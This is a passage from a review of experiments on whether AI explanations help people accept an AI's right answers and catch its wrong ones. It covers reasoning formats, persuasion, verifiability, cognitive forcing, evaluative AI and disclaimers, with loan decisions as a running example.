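Students who saw the model's explanations were more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which explanations of predictive models rarely achieved. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these students did better than they would have alone.

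Most of the gain in accuracy came from students accepting more of the right answers. Students who saw only the answer rejected more than a third of the right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 26.7 points, which added 16 points to accuracy because the answers were right on 60% of the questions. The 20-point rise in error recovery added only 8 points.

The evidence for better error recovery is also weaker. The paper reports the same test statistics for recovery as for accuracy, so one set is probably a copying error. The accuracy result is clearer because the advantage was also significant in separate comparisons with each of the other groups.

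Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit with LSAT questions. Their comparison group saw the AI's confidence, but this can't explain the different results, since students in Cohen and colleagues' study who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only answers. Those students may have read more carefully than workers on an online platform, and ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been clearer than the human expert's.

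Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations worked for logic but not for puzzles. The logic questions are in words, like the explanations, whereas a student with a puzzle has to translate the sentences into shapes. The puzzle explanations may also have been worse, since Claude had trouble counting shapes in some puzzles and the researchers had to add the counts to its prompts. The studies used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't show which reason matters most.

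### Reasoning formats and planted errors

Developers who show users a model's reasoning also have to choose a format for it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats in a study of 50 people recruited from university classes. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual reading problems in each format and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then added one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, to some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

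| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted error | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| One of several attempts, with the share that agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

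The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Participants located 57.1% of the planted errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. They liked the plain format too, but fewer chose it as their favourite.

The series of smaller problems only partly fits this pattern. It tied for second in popularity, and people located 90.5% of the errors in it, but it also produced the most false alarms, in which people reported an error where the reasoning was sound. In the final questionnaire, more people chose it as the best format for critical evaluation than chose any other, perhaps because they noticed how often it led them to suspect an error but not how often those suspicions were wrong.

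Each percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The gap between false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably amounts to about three judgements, so it is weak evidence about any particular format. The problems were also not fully matched across formats, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual reading problems for only two of the six. The difference in locating errors between the plain format and the plan is large enough to take more seriously.

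The task was also easier than the one chatbot users face. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and each flawed solution contained one error in a definite place. A model's own mistakes can run through an entire solution, and a user who isn't looking for them may not read far enough to notice them.

### Persuasion, separate verdicts and uncertainty

Fluent explanations can win people over whether or not the answer is right, so more persuasive ones might do more damage. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. GPT-4o predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Participants saw its prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, then made their own prediction and learned whether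 they were right.

In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations written by GPT-4o did not significantly change people's accuracy, whatever their style. Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, but extreme ones did not, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme ones. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. Newer models had replaced GPT-4o by the time the experiment ended. The researchers generated the explanations again with some of the newer models, found the texts broadly similar and don't expect the results to change much.

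*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reports an experiment on advice based on several kinds of information, in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1's overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, and some saw written explanations.

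People accepted right advice more often with explanations (74.6% of the time, against 69.9% without) but overrode wrong advice about as often (37.7%, against 40.0%). Their accuracy rose by two to four points. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people being more willing to follow an AI that was usually right, since they found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

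Seeing the AI's separate verdicts made people worse at catching its errors when the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict. They overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the separate verdicts weren't shown. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made no difference. If a model recommended refusing a loan after reading the payslips and again after reading the credit record, a loan officer could make the same mistake by treating the two recommendations as independent opinions, even though the same model produced both.

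In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining why a model is uncertain makes people more careful. The 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was, as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind its verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents supported or contradicted the claim.

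| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between groups were not significant. Participants who saw uncertainty explanations may have been slightly more cautious about all verdicts, right or wrong. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

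All three groups used wrong verdicts fairly rarely, which Warren and colleagues attribute to the documents. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than the share who followed links in Kim and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the documents opened on the same screen. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. The option to "do more research" may also have encouraged caution, because people could reject a verdict without a better answer.

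People seem to have read the explanations instead of some of the documents. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. That saves time if the explanation represents the documents accurately, but people who rely on it are less likely to notice when it doesn't.

### Why the results differ

The studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. The table shows how many percentage points an explanation added to the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers. The comparison is with people who saw only the answer or, for fact-checking, only the verdict and its certainty.

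| Task and explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, explanation without sources | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Exam problems, one-sided rationale | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Exam problems, reasoning trace | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| Used-car prices, written explanation | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Fact-checking, explanation of the verdict | +3.3 | +4.0 |

In all but the last row, acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Explanations may therefore help people a little to tell the two apart, as well as making them more willing to agree. The evidence for this is weak, since Mishra and colleagues found that the difference in their own data was not significant. The logic questions stand out because explanations also led people to correct many more wrong answers.

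One possible reason is that readers could check the steps. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, checking could not confirm the answer, because a table of facts about a student doesn't determine whether he passed. The contradiction about Brazil's population also fits this account, since a reader can find it from the explanation alone.

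The visual puzzles fit less well, because explanations didn't help even though the puzzles also contain everything needed for the answer and a student could compare an explanation with the shapes. The effort of checking an explanation may matter as much as whether it can be checked. However, the human expert's explanations of the logic questions were in words and open to the same checks, and accuracy was only 7 points higher with them than with the answer alone.

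Prior knowledge may also matter. Before seeing each of the AI's answers, Palod and colleagues' participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, but only 61.5% with a two-sided rationale. For those who thought they might solve it with more time, the two-sided rationale raised accuracy from 47.4% to 64.0%. Traces helped most among those who said they couldn't solve it, raising accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9%. On these figures, explanations helped people who were unsure and distracted those who already knew. However, few participants knew the answers, and the 61.5% figure could come from as few as 13 judgements.

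People's confidence in their own answers, as distinct from their knowledge, also affects whether they listen to an AI. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle study, students whose answer differed from the AI's switched to it 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. An explanation can do little to help people judge an AI's answer if they have already decided to ignore it.

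Chance could account for much of the remaining variation, because some groups were small and most of these experiments tested few different mistakes. Everyone who answered the logic questions saw the same four wrong answers from ChatGPT-5. If its explanation of just one of them had an obvious flaw that every student noticed, error recovery could rise by as much as 25 points, more than the 20 points that Cohen and colleagues observed. Warren and colleagues' participants also all judged the same four wrong verdicts. Researchers would need to test many more wrong answers, not just recruit more people.

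## Conditions under which explanations help, and what can replace them

Explanations helped students catch a language model's mistakes on logic questions, but they have rarely helped people judge predictions about a stranger's income or conduct. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) offer a general reason for such differences, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's output, and that most explanations don't.

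### The argument from verifiability

The argument is about people who receive an AI's recommendation and then make the final decision. It has five steps:

1. A person with an AI can outperform both the AI and a person alone only by accepting its right outputs more often than its wrong ones.
2. That requires some way of telling whether a particular output is right.
3. People can always solve the task themselves and compare answers, but then the AI has saved them no work.
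4. An explanation therefore helps only if it makes checking the output cheaper than solving the task.
5. Most explanations describe how the model reached its output. That seldom shows whether the output is right, so most explanations don't help.

Suppose someone has to say whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. An AI answers yes and draws a route. The person can trace the line, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. Finding a route could mean exploring hundreds of dead ends, but checking one takes only as long as tracing it. If the line does cross a wall, the answer could still be right, because the maze may have another route.

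A list of feature weights can be completely faithful and still not verify the prediction. With the weights 2, −3 and 1, a loan officer can recalculate the applicant's score of 5. This confirms that the system followed its formula, but not that the applicant would have failed to repay the loan. Conversely, the line through the maze would verify the answer even if the AI had found it in some other way. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability.

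If people could check every output perfectly, even a poor AI would be useful. They would accept its right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves. If the AI is right in a share r of cases and the person alone is right in a share h, whichever cases the AI gets wrong, then

team accuracy = r + (1 − r) × h

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help.

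They support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations didn't enable verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those, people working with the AI did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five tasks, where the explanations did enable verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

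Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the match is less impressive than it looks. They put written arguments about LSAT logic questions among those that don't enable verification, but Cohen and colleagues later found that students who read such arguments from ChatGPT-5 did better than the AI alone. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to measure how long people take to check an explanation and how long they take to solve the task, and do so before knowing whether the explanation helps.

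The second step is also a little too strong, because people can know which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong without being able to check any particular output. Fok and Weld themselves mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

### Explanations that teach or reveal a forbidden factor

An explanation that doesn't help someone verify the current output may still help them with later ones. A loan officer who learns from attributions that the system considers how long applicants have held their jobs might start asking about their work history. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, cites an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without the AI's recommendation made better decisions and learned more. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can teach people about a task, and they limit their argument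 to isolated decisions. This is a substantial limit, because loan officers make many similar decisions.

Now suppose an explanation shows that the bank took 2 points off for the applicant's postcode, which the bank's own rules forbid. The officer still can't tell whether she would repay, but he can see that the refusal rests on something that shouldn't count and recalculate the score without it.

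Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations that reveal a flaw seldom make decisions more accurate. A model often makes mistakes for reasons that sound credible, so the explanation doesn't reveal them. And an output can be right even when the reason for it is bad, so someone who rejects it may reject a correct answer. Both points apply to the postcode, since the applicant might have defaulted. But the officer would still be right to overrule the system, because the bank may not refuse people on that ground. So the argument holds for accuracy, but it doesn't cover decisions that must also rest on permissible grounds.

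### The costs and benefits of checking

People may not check an AI's output even when they could. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice. In its model, people weigh the effort of checking the AI, or of doing the task alone, against the benefit of getting the right answer. Accepting the AI's output takes no effort, but the output is sometimes wrong.

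In a simple version of this model, the AI is wrong in a share w of cases, a right answer is worth v, and checking always leads to the right answer. Checking is worthwhile if

w × v > cost of the effort

If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and each right answer earns 50 cents, checking an answer gains 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns one cent, checking gains only 0.2 cents. An explanation can make checking worth the effort by making it easier. It will make little difference if the task is already easy, or if the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do.

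The researchers tested these predictions in five studies with 731 participants recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the studies, was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

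| Change | Maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a drawn path | Small or medium | No clear difference |
| Adding a drawn path | Large | Lower |
| Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it | Medium or large | Higher |
| Colouring the path blue after it crosses a wall | Large | 0%, in a group of 15 people |
| Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze | Large | Lower |

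In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's path. They were willing to give up more for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a drawn path than for a written one.

Most of the results fit the model, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected drawn paths to reduce overreliance on medium mazes. Written paths were no better than no explanation. Cohen and colleagues' written explanations of visual puzzles may have failed for the same reason.

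However, the mazes were an unusually favourable test because every mistake was visible as a line through a wall. A language model's mistakes are rarely that easy to see. Software that could detect such a line and colour it blue could also withhold the wrong answer instead.

Nobody can check a loan prediction in this way, but the bank can make part of its explanation easy to check. If "one missed payment" came with a date and a link to the account record, the officer could check it in a minute. That would help him catch recording errors, but not mistaken predictions about accurate records.

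### Learning from feedback

People who can't check an output when they see it may still learn from finding out later whether it was right. After enough cases, a loan officer might notice that the system is often wrong when its explanation mentions short employment. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn this way. They re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. In a typical experiment, participants completed about 30 trials in one session, without practice. Participants saw the right answer after each trial in only ten of the studies.

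The estimates below are the team's performance minus the better partner's, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the team did worse.

| Studies | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model. Among studies with explanations, the estimated difference between those with and without feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

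The figure of −0.31 compares people who had an AI and its explanations with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It doesn't compare them with people who had the AI without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations made people perform worse. The positive estimate is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

More importantly, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so researchers may have given feedback mainly in tasks where people and AI complement each other anyway. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed over time, so there is little direct evidence of learning. The title's claim that learning is "crucial" goes beyond the data, but the result justifies an experiment that randomly assigns feedback.

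Feedback would also be hard to provide in the loan case. The bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an officer would get plenty of feedback on mistaken approvals but almost none on mistaken refusals.

### Making people answer first

If people skip explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they see the AI's answer. Doctors similarly use checklists and pauses to interrupt quick judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

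The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
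| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled error recovery, but people without any AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with the forcing designs did about five points worse when the AI was right. These figures combine all three designs, so they don't show how well committing first works by itself. The designs didn't differ significantly from each other, but each group was fairly small.

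People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, the designs increased how often people who enjoy demanding thinking got the whole task right, from 2% to 11%. Among other people, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can make them too attached to their own answers. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who gave their assessment first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Answering first also doesn't make an explanation easier to check. Most recent experiments on reliance already have people answer first, and their results are still mixed.

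### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI systems should often not recommend an answer. He describes two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, but when Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose him.

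Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The person chooses which options to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against each. He argues that this suits the way experts think, since they form a few hypotheses and look for evidence to support or rule out each one. It also leaves people in control and gives them no recommendation to fixate on. The two-sided rationales that Palod and colleagues tested are similar, except that they accompanied an answer. Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort, and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

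Le and colleagues built a version that measures how strongly each feature x supports a hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 40% of borrowers who default have missed a payment before, compared with 10% of those who repay. A missed payment then has a weight of log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = 2 in favour of default. If 30% of defaulters and 60% of those who repay earn at least £30,000, earning that much has a weight of log₂(0.3 / 0.6) = −1, which is evidence against default.

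The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw only the evidence, without being told which price it was for, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices. The AI was right about six of the twelve houses. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of people's probability estimates, so lower is better.

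| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Evaluative AI made people more selective about when they agreed with the AI. With a recommendation, they agreed with the AI 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When they were given evidence for every price, this gap rose to 22 points, and they took no longer.

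When an AI is wrong half the time, any design that makes people less likely to follow it has an advantage. Showing people evidence for every price, instead of a recommendation, reduced their agreement with the AI by 20.6 percentage points when it was wrong and by 6.6 points when it was right. At those rates, showing the evidence would make people less accurate than giving a recommendation if the AI were right more than about 76% of the time. The threshold could be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still choose another wrong one. The evidence could also still mislead people. For one expensive house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone chose medium.

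Kornowicz got a less favourable result with 375 people, who estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The group with evaluative AI, who could click to see evidence for and against, had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. People with evaluative AI took about 52 seconds per estimate, while those with no AI or only a recommendation took about 41. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened both kinds of evidence every time.

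The designs of the two experiments may explain some of the difference. Le and colleagues showed people some evidence by default, and their task had three options. With only two, as in Kornowicz's task or a simple loan decision, evidence for one option is evidence against the other, and there are no further hypotheses to explore. Neither study tested the experienced professionals for whom Miller designed the approach.

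### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Changing the text of a language model's answer takes less work than introducing a new decision procedure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such changes in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The advice was equally likely to be good or bad.

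One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw it with words highlighted in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. A third saw an argument or calculation that led to the answer but didn't state it. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions when their first answer had been different.

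| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both good and bad advice, so it didn't indicate which was which. It may have encouraged people to check the advice, which they can do on a logic question. On the bean jars, where checking is harder, no change significantly improved the ratio.

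The disclaimer result is also fragile. It came from only two LSAT questions, had a p-value of .04, and was one of many comparisons. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

Highlighting probably failed because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give "large" a low probability because "big" would fit just as well, yet give a false number a high one. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Withholding the answer took the most time, and on the bean jars it also made some people ignore good advice, presumably because they didn't want to finish the calculation. All four groups had answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment measures what these changes add to a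 commit-first design.

### Reasons to explain that don't depend on accuracy

The experiments mostly test whether a loan officer makes better decisions with an explanation. An applicant, however, needs an explanation to contest the decision. If the bank tells her that it counted a missed payment, she can produce a receipt that the officer has never seen. Explanations might lead to such a correction in only one case in a thousand, too few to affect average accuracy, but the correction would still matter greatly to that applicant. EU law reflects this view by requiring explanations that enable people to contest decisions. This defence of explanations needs its own evidence, such as a finding that applicants who receive them correct more errors than those who don't.

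Developers use explanations to find faults in the model. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits than to individual decisions. The cost-benefit model supports this. If an engineer spends a day studying explanations and finds that a classifier depends on the word "Posting", correcting that fault can fix every later output. A loan officer who spends an hour on one explanation can correct at most one decision.

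The argument from respect is moral. A bank that gives its reasons treats the applicant as someone who can understand and answer them, even if the refusal stands. On this view, the bank owes her an explanation whether or not explanations improve its decisions. A critic could reply that the bank would show her more respect by letting her meet someone with the power to change the decision than by giving her a list of attributions. The bank could offer both, and knowing why the system refused her would help her prepare for the meeting.

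An explanation must be faithful to serve any of the three purposes, though faithfulness may matter less when someone is checking a single answer. A false explanation would lead the engineer to fix the wrong fault and the applicant to contest grounds the bank never used. It might also make the applicant feel respected, but the bank would be deceiving her.
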